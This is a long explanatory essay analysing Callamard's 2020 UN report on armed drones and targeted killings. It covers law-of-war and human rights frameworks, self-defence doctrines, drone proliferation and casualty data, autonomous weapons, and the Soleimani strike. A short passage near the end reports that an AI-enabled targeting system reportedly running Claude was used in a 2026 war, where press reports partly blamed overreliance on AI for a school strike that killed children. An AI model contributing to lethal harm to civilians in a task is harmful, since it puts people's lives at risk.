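# Agnès Callamard's 2020 UN report on armed drones and targeted killings

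## What is the report, and which law does it apply to drone killings?

Agnès Callamard's *Use of armed drones for targeted killings* (2020) is a United Nations report concerned mainly with killings that one state carries out inside another. A targeted killing is an intentional, premeditated use of lethal force against a particular person. Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry weapons, and their operators may be thousands of kilometres away. Most of Callamard's legal argument would also apply to targeted killings by a sniper or a car bomb.

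Callamard, a French human rights specialist, wrote the report as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. She held the post from 2016 to 2021 and then led Amnesty International. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states, appoints special rapporteurs as unpaid, independent experts to follow one subject and report on it. They do not speak for the UN and cannot bind any state, so their reports can persuade only through reasoning and evidence.

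Callamard's human rights mandate covers violations of the right to life in both peace and armed conflict, as her predecessor, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, explained in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). The Council resolution that sets out the mandate refers to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, and gives the rapporteur a role concerning war crimes.

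The unedited version of Callamard's report, *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2020), is dated 29 June. She presented the report to the Council on 9 July, and the UN issued the edited final text under a new title on 15 August. Of its 40 pages, 18 are an annex on the US drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad airport on 3 January 2020. The UN printed the annex as received and only in English. The annex restarts paragraph numbering at 1, so "paragraph 37" could refer to a passage in either the main report or the annex.

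### What earlier UN experts had said about drones

UN experts had been writing about these killings for a decade. Philip Alston, rapporteur from 2004 to 2010, devoted a study to them in May 2010. He wrote in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010) that a few states' policies permitting targeted killings, including on other states' territory, had blurred and expanded the boundaries of the law. According to Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010), he called for an end to CIA drone strikes and thought missile strikes were defensible only when regular US forces carried them out and could not take the insurgents alive.

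In 2013, Heyns accepted that drones are not illegal weapons but worried about states loosening the rules to suit them. A year later, Ben Emmerson, who held a separate UN mandate on counter-terrorism, reviewed 37 strikes that had reportedly killed or injured civilians. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2014) also listed eight groups of legal questions on which he found no settled agreement among states. Callamard takes a firm position on several of these questions.

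All three were writing about strikes on armed groups. Heyns explicitly set aside wars between states because nobody was then using drones in them. That reason no longer held after the Soleimani strike, which Callamard describes as the first time a state used an armed drone to kill a senior official of a second state on the soil of a third. She therefore had to work out how her predecessors' legal framework applies between states.

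### Three bodies of law, all of which a strike must satisfy

The legal framework has three parts. The law on the use of force, chiefly in the UN Charter, determines when a state may use force against or inside another state. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, limits whom and what the parties to an armed conflict may attack. Human rights law sets out what a state owes individuals. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most states have joined, bans arbitrary killing.

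In paragraph 30 Callamard adopts Heyns's rule that a drone strike is lawful only if it meets the requirements of every body of law that applies to it. A state can have a valid claim of self-defence under the Charter and still kill someone unlawfully, because the Charter governs what states owe one another, while human rights law and the law of war protect people. Paragraph 36 adds that breaching the Charter can also breach human rights law. It follows the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, in holding that a state that kills people while committing aggression automatically violates article 6, even if its soldiers observe the law of war throughout.

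The three bodies of law share some terms but define them differently, which causes much confusion. In self-defence, proportionality compares the force used with the force needed to halt an attack. In the law of war, it forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. In human rights law, it ties the force to the danger that the suspect poses to other people. "Imminent" also varies in meaning, and Heyns warned against applying the Charter's meaning to human rights law or the reverse.

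The law of war and human rights law can give different answers about the same killing. Suppose two states are at war, and an officer of one is asleep, alone and unarmed, in a farmhouse a hundred kilometres behind the front. The enemy has a drone overhead and a commando team at the door that could arrest him at no risk. On the traditional reading of the law of war, the enemy may fire the missile because the officer is a combatant, he has not surrendered, and no civilian is nearby. Under human rights law, the killing is unlawful because he is not threatening anyone's life at that moment and could be arrested instead.

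The human rights standard is demanding. When British agents shot members of the Provisional IRA in Gibraltar, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life because, as Heyns summarises the judgment, the authorities could have arrested the suspects when they arrived. In a 2013 interim report, reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross's online casebook, Emmerson wrote that a list of named military targets based on reliable intelligence is a model of careful targeting in an armed conflict, but that outside one, human rights law forbids almost any operation whose main purpose is to kill.

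### Which law governs when the answers differ

When two bodies of law conflict, the usual answer is to apply the more specific one, a principle lawyers call *lex specialis*. The authority for applying it here is a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons by the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The court held that the right to life continues in wartime, but that the law of war determines which killings count as "arbitrary". On that view, the sleeping officer's death is lawful under both bodies of law, because human rights law uses the law of war's test. Both the United States and Russia had argued for this position before the court.

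There is a serious case against adding a further test of necessity to the law of war. States wrote that law for exactly these situations, and they had already weighed military need against humanity when they decided that a soldier is a target because he is a soldier. Heyns reports this argument from the law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt, who was attacking a narrower proposal that fighters should capture when killing is plainly unnecessary. If the rules already account for necessity, testing for it again in each case reopens a question that states have settled. It also leaves commanders less sure in advance of what the law allows.

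In paragraphs 37 to 40, Callamard gives three reasons, of unequal strength, for rejecting the theory that a special body of law displaces a general one. The first is that the general rules on how bodies of law relate do not support it. The second is that states have done little to confirm the theory in practice, and that the court itself moved away from it. In its 2005 judgment in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda*, the court called for considering both bodies of law and did not mention *lex specialis*. The evidence from the court is weaker than it looks, because the court had still used the phrase in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, and considering both bodies of law does not settle which prevails when they conflict. Eight years after the Congo judgment, Heyns still gave the 1996 formula as the court's position.

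Her last reason is specific to drones. The ICRC holds that the law of war does not allow a party to pursue fighters into countries outside the conflict, because otherwise the whole world could become a battlefield. If that is right, the law of war does not permit many drone strikes, so it cannot displace other law in those cases. But Emmerson had listed this question as unsettled.

Whether human rights law conflicts with the law of war depends on what it means for the law of war to "permit" a killing. If it gives a right to kill enemy soldiers, human rights law cannot take that right away without a conflict. A note to paragraph 12 of the annex gives another reading, which Callamard attributes to the ICRC, in which the law of war only prohibits conduct and "permits" whatever it does not prohibit. On that reading there is no conflict, and another body of law can prohibit more. The sleeping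 officer's killers would then have broken human rights law but not the law of war, which is enough to make the killing unlawful.

To show where the choice matters, paragraph 41 sorts drone strikes into four scenarios:

- The strike takes place outside any armed conflict. Human rights law governs, and Callamard considers this case clear.
- The strike takes place amid active fighting, alongside exchanges of fire and conventional air raids.
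- A conflict exists somewhere in the country or region, but the strike hits a place, or comes at a time, with no military activity.
- The strike is itself the first use of force and may start an international armed conflict, with nothing else before or after it that would amount to one.

Callamard and her opponents would judge strikes in the middle of a battle in much the same way. In note 87, she writes that human rights law continues to apply there but that lawyers should assess the strike by the principles of the law of war, above all those that protect civilians. They disagree mainly about strikes far from any battlefield and isolated first strikes. In paragraph 40, Callamard writes that situations in which the two bodies of law lead to different results are "few and far between", but she counts the Soleimani strike among them in paragraph 11 of the annex.

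### Systemic integration

Callamard prefers "systemic integration", which means reading the law of war and human rights law together, in context, without letting either displace the other. The approach is based on article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of other relevant rules that bind the parties. The alternative is to apply whichever law best protects the victim, but she observes that the law of war would then never apply.

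Callamard's main example is a 2006 judgment of the Supreme Court of Israel, *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*. The court accepted that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack while they do so. But it held that the army may not attack such a person if a less harmful means is available, and should arrest, interrogate and try the suspect if it can. The court recognised that this will not always be feasible and asked for each case to be assessed individually.

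The ruling illustrates the method well, since it starts with a target whom the law of war allows to be attacked and adds a question from human rights law. It is weaker evidence of an international rule. In the passage Callamard quotes, the court bases the duty on the principle of proportionality in Israeli domestic law, and it is discussing civilians who join the fighting, so the passage does not cover the sleeping officer. Her other sources apply more broadly but have less authority. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights says that capturing an otherwise lawful target is the best way to respect the right to life where military necessity does not require lethal force. The ICRC says that killing an enemy where there is manifestly no need would defy basic notions of humanity, a position Callamard herself calls controversial. In 2013 Heyns thought it was too early to tell how that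 controversy would be resolved, and he urged states to capture where feasible "whether or not they recognize this as a legal obligation".

Paragraph 49 describes two ways to carry out the integration. A lawyer can use one body of law to interpret the other, so that the target's status as a combatant may no longer settle the matter. Or the lawyer can assess the strike separately under both, then ask whether the context allows or requires the extra limits of human rights law. Either way, the relevant factors in paragraph 50 include the place, the circumstances, the chance of armed resistance and the planning behind the operation. For the officer in the farmhouse, all of these point to arrest. If he were instead in a guarded compound and his men would shoot at any arrest party, the missile strike would be much easier to defend, even though he would pose no more of an immediate threat.

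Callamard admits in note 98 that her method may lead people to use the two bodies of law interchangeably, or to import concepts from the law of war in ways that damage human rights law as a whole. Military lawyers would worry instead that the law of war loses its clear distinctions. Paragraph 37 of the annex gives them some support, because she expects her method to end up "playing down the combatant status" of the target. She does not say how much weight that status would keep, so two careful lawyers could apply paragraph 50 to the same strike and disagree.

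In paragraph 87 of the unedited version, Callamard writes that human rights law "continues to apply" in armed conflicts. The final text has "should continue to apply", which sounds like a wish rather than a statement of the law. The change was most likely editorial, since paragraph 87 opens the list of recommendations and almost everything else in that list uses "should". Paragraph 34 of the final text is the better passage to cite for her view of existing law, because there she still calls the continued application of human rights law a well-established principle.

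### Three "distortions" of self-defence

The law on the use of force also protects the state whose territory the drone enters, and Callamard argues that a few influential governments have stretched its rules. The UN Charter bans force between states, and she counts three exceptions: the Security Council authorises it, the territorial state consents, or the attacking state is defending itself against an armed attack under Article 51. She accepts that a state may act in self-defence slightly before an attack if the attack is truly imminent. Her test for imminence comes from a diplomatic letter of 1842, which requires a threat "instant, overwhelming and leaving no choice of means, no moment of deliberation". Some states and scholars reject any self-defence before an attack has occurred.

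The first distortion, in paragraph 54, concerns time. On the expansive view, an attack counts as imminent if it will come soon, but also if the threatened state would lose its chance to prevent it by waiting any longer. In her notes, Callamard traces this view to a speech by the British attorney general and to Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, who published principles on self-defence against armed groups in 2012.

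Bethlehem's version is more careful than the word "distortion" suggests. As Callamard summarises it, a state should consider the nature and immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, whether there is a pattern of continuing armed activity, the likely scale of the harm, and whether it will have another opportunity to act effectively with less harm to bystanders. It needs a reasonable and objective basis for its conclusion, but it may act without knowing when, where or how the attack will come. A group that plans bombings in secret does not mass troops on a border, so a government that waits for the 1842 standard to be met may not learn that it has been until the bomb goes off. The test also restrains states, because one that expects a later chance to act with less harm to bystanders has a reason to wait.

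The approach gives up a test that outsiders can apply. They can at least try to establish afterwards whether an attack was about to happen. But to judge whether it was probable enough, and whether the strike was the last good opportunity to stop it, they would need intelligence that the state behind the strike holds and seldom publishes.

The Obama administration's published legal policy, which Callamard cites in paragraph 55, held that once a state has lawfully begun to use force in self-defence against a group, it need not reassess imminence before each later strike. If the state also claims to be at war with the group wherever its members are, it can use a single justification for strikes in any number of countries for years. The ICRC rejects the idea of one global war of this kind and classifies each situation on its own facts. Callamard adds in paragraph 57 that the argument conflates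 two bodies of law, since a valid claim of self-defence does not establish that a particular strike complied with the law of war.

The last distortion, of sovereignty, is better known as the unwilling or unable doctrine. Under this doctrine, a state may strike an armed group in another country without consent if the host state will not or cannot stop the threat. Callamard answers in paragraph 59 that, on the prevalent understanding, self-defence justifies such a strike only if the group's actions are attributable to the host state. Otherwise the attacker needs the host's consent or Security Council authorisation, and without either it violates the host's sovereignty and may be committing aggression.

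Her predecessors were less sure. Heyns agreed that most commentators had taken the restrictive view before 11 September 2001, but he thought that state practice since then "suggests that international law may now permit" self-defence against a group whose acts no state is responsible for. He treated the unwilling or unable test only as part of showing that force was necessary, never as a justification in its own right, and suggested that the attacker might first have to ask the host state to act. Emmerson listed the whole matter as unresolved. Callamard's paragraph 59 is therefore better read as one side of a continuing dispute than as settled law, though decisions of the International Court of Justice support her side.

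Alston objected that other states might invoke the same broad right against people they considered terrorists, which he told the *New York Times* in 2010 "would cause chaos", as quoted in The Nation's *UN Slams US Drone Killings*. By 2019 Turkey was claiming self-defence for its operation in northern Syria, and Callamard cites this claim in the same note as the American policy. Until January 2020, however, states using drones had stretched self-defence only to cover strikes on armed groups.

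## What does the report say about the spread, harm and autonomy of armed drones?

A loose reading of self-defence can do more harm when more governments are able to act on it. Callamard argues that armed drones are spreading quickly, in what she calls the "second drone age", and that they kill far more bystanders than their users admit. According to one UN account of the report, she also discusses autonomous weapons, but the report never mentions them.

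### Who has armed drones

In paragraph 7, Callamard reports that at least 102 countries had military drones in active service by 2020. About 40 had armed drones or were buying them, and 35 reportedly had class III drones, the largest and most lethal class. She also names 11 states that had allegedly flown drones since 2015 for purposes including the use of force.

These figures measure different things. Class III is a size category, and her examples include the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance aircraft, so a state can be among the 35 without having an armed drone. Her count of at least 20 armed groups also includes groups with only unarmed drones. The groups range from the Houthis in Yemen and the Islamic State (ISIL) to a Mexican drug cartel. Some used drones heavily. Iraqi forces and their allies in Mosul faced 82 of them within 24 hours in 2017, and Khalifa Haftar's forces in Libya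 had carried out more than 600 drone strikes. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, found that domestic extremists were including drones in their attack plots, inspired by the use of drones on the battlefield.

*Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), by the British monitoring group Drone Wars UK, provides the most useful later count. It lists 48 states operating armed medium-altitude, long-endurance drones in March 2025, with Italy, Kenya and the Maldives among the newcomers. The growth is probably larger than the rise from Callamard's 40 suggests, because her figure included states that were still buying. According to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones*, updated in November 2026, Turkey alone has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since the start of 2021, so a good many of the 40 probably had none in service in 2020.

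The Australian Army Research Centre gives a far higher figure of 118 countries with armed military drones, up from more than 40 in 2024. The two numbers are probably based on different definitions, since over 70 countries are unlikely to have armed their drones for the first time in about two years. The higher number would be a plausible count of countries with military drones of any kind, since Callamard already counted 102 of those in 2020.

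### A forecast that aged badly

In paragraph 10, Callamard repeats a forecast that over 40 per cent of drones would be armed within ten years, and that some 90 per cent of the armed ones would be class III. The forecast's origin is unclear. The note in the unedited version attributes it to an article about Russian drones, while the note in the final text lists only a Danish study that cites it, *Military drones in Europe* (2019). That study compares 17 European countries, so the forecast may not have covered the whole world.

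The ten years run to 2030, but the class III part of the forecast already looks wrong. The drones that now do most of the killing in Ukraine are small, cheap and numerous. *Minding the drone gap* (Andersson and Simon, 2024) reports that Ukraine's military leadership said in May 2024 that drones were killing more soldiers on both sides than anything else. By late 2025 drones accounted for 70 per cent of Russian deaths and injuries in the war, according to *West 'poorly equipped' for future drone wars* (Harding, 2025). That article covers a think-tank report that faulted Western governments for not building hundreds of thousands of drones, and nobody is building class III aircraft in such numbers. The 40 per cent part is harder to test, because the available counts are of states and don't show what share of all drones carry weapons.

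The shift also affects the count of 48 states, because Drone Wars UK leaves out one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit the target. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter on developments in 2025, describes these drones as becoming more like short-range missiles. It also finds that states are producing and exporting many kinds of armed drones at much higher rates than before. The number of states that could kill someone with a drone is therefore higher than 48, but it is hard to say by how much.

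Callamard's technical description is out of date for the same reason. In paragraph 12 she describes large drones that stay up for over 20 hours and fly more than 1,000 km, and smaller ones with a range of about 100 km. Until recently only the large ones had the satellite links that let a crew fly them from beyond the horizon. IISS (2026), a London defence institute, explains that Russian and Ukrainian forces now use drones carrying radio relays to pass the signal to small attack drones flying low and far away. Killing a chosen person at long range may soon no longer require an expensive aircraft.

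### Why governments want them

In paragraph 13, Callamard lists six attractions of drones. She describes them as efficient, because killing someone with a drone costs less than finding and arresting them, and adaptable, because many kinds of user can fly them in many settings. Their use is deniable because they can be flown from a distance, and because a state and an armed group in the same area may fly the same model. They are effective in that the attacker can hit the target at almost no risk to itself, and acceptable in that the public sees drone warfare as nearly bloodless. The last attraction is political gain, since killing a famous enemy without losing a soldier is popular even if it does not bring victory any closer.

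The first of these matters most to her legal argument, because it gives states a financial reason to avoid the arrests that human rights law requires. Alston made a related point in 2010, in a passage reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that collects the rapporteurs' writing on the subject. He thought a missile fired from a drone was legally no different from one fired from a helicopter, but he worried that commanders who risk none of their own people would be tempted to stretch the rules on whom they may kill.

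### The "surgical strike"

Supporters argue that drones also spare civilians. A drone can watch one place for about 14 hours, which gives its crew time to learn who lives there and to wait until the target is alone. Because the crew is in no danger, it doesn't need to fire in a hurry. Alston accepted that this kind of surveillance could help an army take precautions before an attack, and that the claim of greater precision "may well be true to an extent".

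Callamard's reply, in paragraphs 15 to 18, is mostly about what happens before a strike. A precise missile can still hit the wrong person if the intelligence used to choose the target is wrong. That intelligence passes through several teams, agencies and sometimes countries, and much of it starts with informers.

Callamard distinguishes two ways of choosing a target. In a personality strike, the attacker has identified a particular individual using intelligence from various agencies. In a signature strike, the attacker does not need to know who the person is, and relies on characteristics associated with terrorists, such as carrying weapons or making bombs, together with data such as age and sex. Where many men own rifles, a wedding party and a group of fighters may look alike from the air. Callamard considers signature strikes "immensely problematic" and cites the legal scholar Kevin Jon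 Heller's finding that a significant number of American ones violated the law of war (note 34). She does not claim that all of them did. Someone making a bomb for use in an ongoing battle could be a lawful target even if nobody knew their name.

Much of this criticism applies to other weapons too. Alston found on his visit to Afghanistan that international forces had often based crewed air strikes and ground raids on faulty intelligence. He thought that a drone crew thousands of miles away might be at an even greater disadvantage, but he did not base this on a comparison of casualty rates. Callamard needs figures to show that drones are worse for civilians than the alternatives.

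### How good are the casualty figures?

In paragraph 19(a), Callamard writes that classified data on Afghanistan in 2010–2011 reportedly showed that American drone strikes were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than conventional air attacks. It is the only figure in the list that compares drones with another weapon. Her source is a March 2020 interview with Lawrence Lewis, an analyst who had studied civilian casualties in US operations. The report does not state how many strikes the analysis covered, or whether the drones and the jets were attacking similar targets. In the same note, Lewis says that the United States had since taken steps to address risk factors in training and in how it used drones. If training could reduce the problem, it was at least partly caused by how people used drones.

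Citing Lewis again, Callamard writes in paragraph 23 that initial military estimates in Iraq and Syria missed 57 per cent of the casualties that eventually came to light. This fits her explanation that armies undercount casualties when they have no investigators on the ground and rely on video from the air. It does not show that drones caused more casualties than other aircraft, and she does not say that the studies covered only drone strikes.

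The first Yemen figure, that drones caused over 80 per cent of civilian deaths between 2009 and 2014, comes from a 2014 study that a note in the unedited version also credits to Lewis. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the strikes drones carried out. If drones carried out 90 per cent of the strikes and caused 80 per cent of the deaths, they killed fewer civilians per strike than other weapons did.

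The remaining numbers for Yemen and Pakistan come from Reprieve, a human rights organisation that campaigns against drone killings. In Yemen, strikes aimed repeatedly at 17 men killed 273 other people. In Pakistan, strikes that missed 24 men killed 874 others, including 142 children. The final text dates the Pakistan figures to 2015, but Reprieve published the study in November 2014, as the web address in Callamard's note shows. The unedited version also had the wrong year, with "2015 figures show", which was edited to "In Pakistan in 2015". The final text also refers to "Pakistani drone strikes", although the study, according to its title, is about the US drone programme. The mistake is easy to miss because Pakistan did carry out its first drone strike in 2015, as Callamard notes in paragraph 8.

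Even with the date corrected, 874 deaths for 24 targets is not a typical ratio, because Reprieve looked at men whom the United States had tried to kill more than once and so selected cases in which earlier strikes had failed. The "other people" killed were also not necessarily civilians. Callamard adds that these strikes accounted for 35 per cent of confirmed civilian casualties in Pakistan. If all 874 had been civilians, that share would imply a total of about 2,500, a figure she does not give. The study does support the conclusion that a strike on a named man often killed other people and left him alive.

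Paragraph 19(d) is the weakest item. Callamard lists three cases as harm from drone strikes: about 200 alleged deaths in Mosul, an attack on a mosque in Aleppo and an attack on a school in Raqqa. But the coalition fighting ISIL also used crewed aircraft, and she does not identify the aircraft in any of the three cases. She also places Mosul in Syria, though she correctly placed it in Iraq ten paragraphs earlier. These cases should not count as evidence about drones unless a separate source identifies what carried out the attacks.

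So the figures are good evidence that drones do not guarantee few civilian deaths and that first official counts can be far too low, but poor evidence that drones are inherently worse than other weapons. Callamard does not quite make that last claim. In paragraph 21 she accepts, again partly on the basis of Lewis's work, that armed forces have reduced civilian casualties through better coordination, data analysis, training and review of past strikes.

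People living under drones report constant fear, and Callamard cites research on post-traumatic stress and disrupted daily life, though she concedes that nobody has studied these effects systematically (para. 20). She also warns that counting only civilian deaths can give the false impression that the intended targets were lawful (note 31).

### Does the report discuss autonomous weapons?

The words "autonomous" and "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the final text or its annex. The closest reference is the phrase "unmanned robots" in the title of a 2013 study in note 101. In paragraphs 11 and 12, Callamard describes drones that are getting faster, smaller and more lethal, but people fly them and order the strikes. In paragraph 29, she asks for oversight that keeps pace with "technological and weapons developments", which could cover autonomy but also other advances, such as better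 missiles.

The omission is a little surprising, since Alston and Heyns had both written about autonomous weapons as rapporteurs. *Military drones in Europe*, which Callamard cites twice, also predicts that increasing autonomy will help shape the next generation of drones.

The confusion seems to come from a UN News article, *All drone strikes 'in self-defence' should go before Security Council*, published when Callamard presented the report on 9 July 2020. It reports her as saying that more than a third of the countries with military drones are thought to possess "the largest and deadliest autonomous weapons". The figure matches the 35 states in paragraph 7 of the report, which has the word "class" where UN News has "autonomous weapons". Millard's (2020) article for the news agency AFP, *World entering new military 'drone age'*, described the same presentation correctly. Neither Millard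 nor the UK Defence Journal, which reprinted her press statement and the report's introduction, quotes any remark from her about autonomy.

Callamard warned about autonomous weapons later, as head of Amnesty International. In the organisation's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023), she says that such weapons risk "automating killing". She argues that they cannot judge people's intentions, refuse an illegal order or reliably recognise an attempt to surrender, and she calls for binding law to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. This statement is a better source for her view on autonomous weapons than the 2020 report.

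### Which of her concerns carry over?

Heyns had set out the difference between armed drones and autonomous weapons in a 2014 report to the Human Rights Council. Neither has a person on board, but human operators on the ground decide whom an armed drone targets and when it fires. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The difference does not depend on size, so a small quadcopter that selects and attacks targets on its own is autonomous even though a larger class III drone with a remote crew is not.

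Callamard's concern about identifying targets applies most directly to autonomous drones. Signature strikes already select people by their observable traits, and software can match traits much faster than analysts can. If carrying a rifle is poor evidence that someone is a fighter, software that uses it as evidence will make the same mistake many more times.

Autonomous weapons make responsibility harder to assign. Callamard complains in paragraph 24 that many agencies can be involved with drones without any of them being responsible, but in a drone strike someone at least decided to fire. With an autonomous weapon, investigators would have to look to the commander who activated it, or to the people who designed and approved it. Finding out what happened could become easier or harder, since a machine's records might be more reliable than a crew's memory, but only help if the state lets outsiders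 see them. Alston, who first raised the subject as rapporteur in 2010, also wanted governments to consider how robotic weapons might improve compliance with the law.

### Autonomous weapons since 2020

Heyns wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet deployed an autonomous weapon. By May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a ban, had told the UN that armies had reportedly used weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy" in Gaza and Ukraine. That phrase is vaguer than Heyns's definition and could cover a weapon that steers itself for the last stretch of its flight after a person has chosen the target.

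Most of the UN's work on the subject has taken place under a treaty on conventional weapons, outside the Human Rights Council. Heyns argued in 2016 that the Council should stay involved, because the other UN bodies do not play the same role when police use such weapons. In resolution 51/22 of October 2022, the Council asked its advisory committee to study how new military technologies affect human rights.

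The treaty talks were slow. A review conference in December 2021 ended without agreement after opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. The General Assembly held its first meeting on the subject in May 2025, by which time more than 120 states had publicly backed a new treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

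Those rules may not cover software that helps people choose targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

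Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web. If Amodei is right about the human decision, Maven is not an autonomous weapon by Heyns's test, and the Minab strike is closer to the intelligence failures Callamard describes in paragraphs 16 and 17. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

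## Was the killing of Qassem Soleimani lawful?

The US missile that killed Qassem Soleimani hit its intended target, so the dispute over his death is about whether the strike was lawful. Soleimani was a major general who commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) that operates abroad and supports allied militias. One of these militias, Kata'ib Hezbollah, had been firing rockets at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and on 27 December 2019 it killed a US contractor. Two days later, US aircraft bombed the militia, reportedly killing 24 people.

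Soleimani landed in Baghdad from Damascus at about 1 a.m. on 3 January 2020, reportedly at the invitation of Iraq's prime minister. Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis met him there. Al-Muhandis had founded Kata'ib Hezbollah and was deputy commander of the Popular Mobilization Forces, a group of militias within Iraq's armed forces. Moments after their convoy left the airport, the drone strike killed both men, four other members of the Popular Mobilization Forces and four other members of the IRGC. On 8 January Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq, injuring more than 100 US troops. Iran then shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board, and said it had done so by mistake.

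### Was there an armed conflict?

Which law applied to Soleimani's killing depends on whether the United States and Iran were in an armed conflict. If they were, his rank made him a lawful target under the law of war, whatever he was doing that night. Otherwise human rights law applied, and the United States could kill him only to protect life. Common Dreams (2020) points out that the two countries were not in direct conventional hostilities when he died, and that President Trump said he had acted "to stop a war". By contrast, the United States and Japan were fighting an all-out war when American pilots killed the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto in 1943.

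A conflict is easiest to establish under the first-shot theory, which holds that a single use of force by one state against another is enough to start one. The ICRC supports this theory. In a commentary quoted in *Whose Armed Conflict?*, it accepts that one state can start a conflict even if the other never responds, and it sets no minimum level of violence. The aim is to protect people, so that a soldier captured in the first minute of a border skirmish has the rights of a prisoner of war. Miloš Hrnjaz applied the theory to Iran and the United States in an article published 17 days before Soleimani's death and announced in the Geneva Academy's *New War Report Article Analyses the June 2019 International Armed Conflict* (2019). He found that Iran had started a conflict in June 2019 by shooting down an unarmed American drone, and that the conflict had probably ended because there was no further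 fighting.

Callamard numbers five difficulties with the theory in paragraphs 19 to 31 of the annex:

1. It gives too many answers. The incidents of 2019 could have started dozens of conflicts, a single continuous one, or none.
2. Most scholars who studied the incidents did not conclude that they had started a conflict.
3. Neither government spoke as if it were at war. Even afterwards, Washington declared that it was "not currently engaged in any use of force against Iran".
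4. It is unclear whether the conflict would be with Iran, Iraq or both, and the war zone might consist of a car and the asphalt around it.
5. There may be valid reasons to think that the strike did start a conflict. A Western government would surely treat the killing of a top general as an act of war, and the law of war would at least oblige the attacker to protect civilians.

The fifth is a concession. The second and third are also weak, because a conflict can exist whatever governments call it. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* describes armed conflict as a factual state of hostilities that needs neither a declaration nor recognition of war, and Callamard accepts this in paragraph 25.

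Her better argument is that the strike took place in Iraq, which was not at war with the United States or Iran. She objects to exposing Iraqi civilians to "proportional" harm merely because a wanted man is nearby. Opinio Juris' *Taking Territory of a Third State Seriously* (2020) also limits the first-shot theory to strikes in or against the territory of one of the parties. That limit seems too strict, because Iran's missiles of 8 January also landed in Iraq, and it would be odd to say that a barrage of ballistic missiles against American troops was not a conflict with the United States.

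Callamard also warns that the theory could make every soldier in the world a legitimate target. She quotes Janik (2020), in *Soleimani and Targeted Killings of Enemy Combatants*, who feared that it would "effectively evaporate the distinction between war and peace". But the UN Charter would still forbid a first strike, even if the law of war did not. Eliav Lieblich, in Just Security's *Targeted Killing of General Soleimani*, sees a danger in the opposite rule, under which the law of war would not cover a first strike. The soldiers who carried it out would lose their immunity from prosecution, and it would be hard to explain why soldiers who fought later in the same unlawful war should keep theirs.

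Talmon and Heipertz (2020), in *The U.S. killing of Iranian General Qasem Soleimani*, avoid the oddities of a war consisting of a single strike. They argue that Iran had been attacking US forces through Kata'ib Hezbollah since November 2019, so the killing was one more episode in a low-intensity war already under way. This is the most persuasive case for treating Soleimani as a lawful target, but it works only if Iran controlled the militia's attacks, which they admit they cannot establish. Callamard complains in paragraph 21 that they ignore that these events happened in Iraq, which is not quite fair. They devote a whole section to Iraq's rights, though they do not ask whether the location affects the existence of a conflict.

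In *The Killing of Qassem Soleimani*, Hodges tries to justify the strike without relying on Iranian control of Kata'ib Hezbollah. He was the senior lawyer for the US-led special operations task force in Iraq at the time, but wrote in a personal capacity. He argues that Soleimani was in effect a leader of the militia and so a target in its fighting with the United States. He cites General Mark Milley, the top US officer, who was "100 percent" confident that Soleimani had approved the fatal rocket attack. He also cites al-Muhandis's presence at the airport, which shows influence at most. Callamard rules out this kind of conflict in paragraph 14 because Soleimani was an officer of a state. That reason is insufficient, since a general can also run a militia in another country.

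### The human rights test

Callamard chooses to apply human rights law in paragraph 39. The United States denies that its human rights obligations apply abroad, so on its view this part of the annex is irrelevant. Talmon and Heipertz call that largely a minority position, but they object on narrower grounds. A human rights treaty protects people abroad only if they are within a state's "jurisdiction", which usually means that the state controls the area or has physical power over the person. In the *Banković* case, the European Court of Human Rights held that killing someone in an air strike did not meet this test.

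Callamard relies on the Human Rights Committee's test, which is whether a state has power over a person's enjoyment of the right to life. She argues in paragraph 43 that tracking a man and deciding to kill him is as much power as a state can have. She supports this with a 2015 English judgment, although the Court of Appeal took a narrower view in 2016. Her position is logical, because otherwise a state would owe human rights to a man it arrests abroad but not to one it kills there in a strike. The courts have not uniformly accepted it.

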